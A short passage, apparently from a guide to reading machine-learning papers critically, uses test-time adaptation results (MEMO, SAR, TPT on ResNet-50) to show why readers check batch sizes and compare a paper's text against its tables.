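*Adapt in the Wild* shows why the batch-size check matters. For a ResNet-50 with group normalization and a batch size of 1, its table lists 31.2% accuracy for MEMO and 53.8% for SAR², a streaming method. The paper explains in the text that MEMO cannot use earlier images, but its table doesn't separate methods like MEMO from streaming methods.

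Checking the text against the tables takes only a few minutes and can catch serious mistakes. When discussing the ResNet-50 results on fine-grained datasets, Sheng and colleagues give TPT's average accuracy as 55.7%, but their table gives 57.80%. Unadapted CLIP averages 55.84%, so a reader who relied on the text would conclude that TPT made the model slightly worse.
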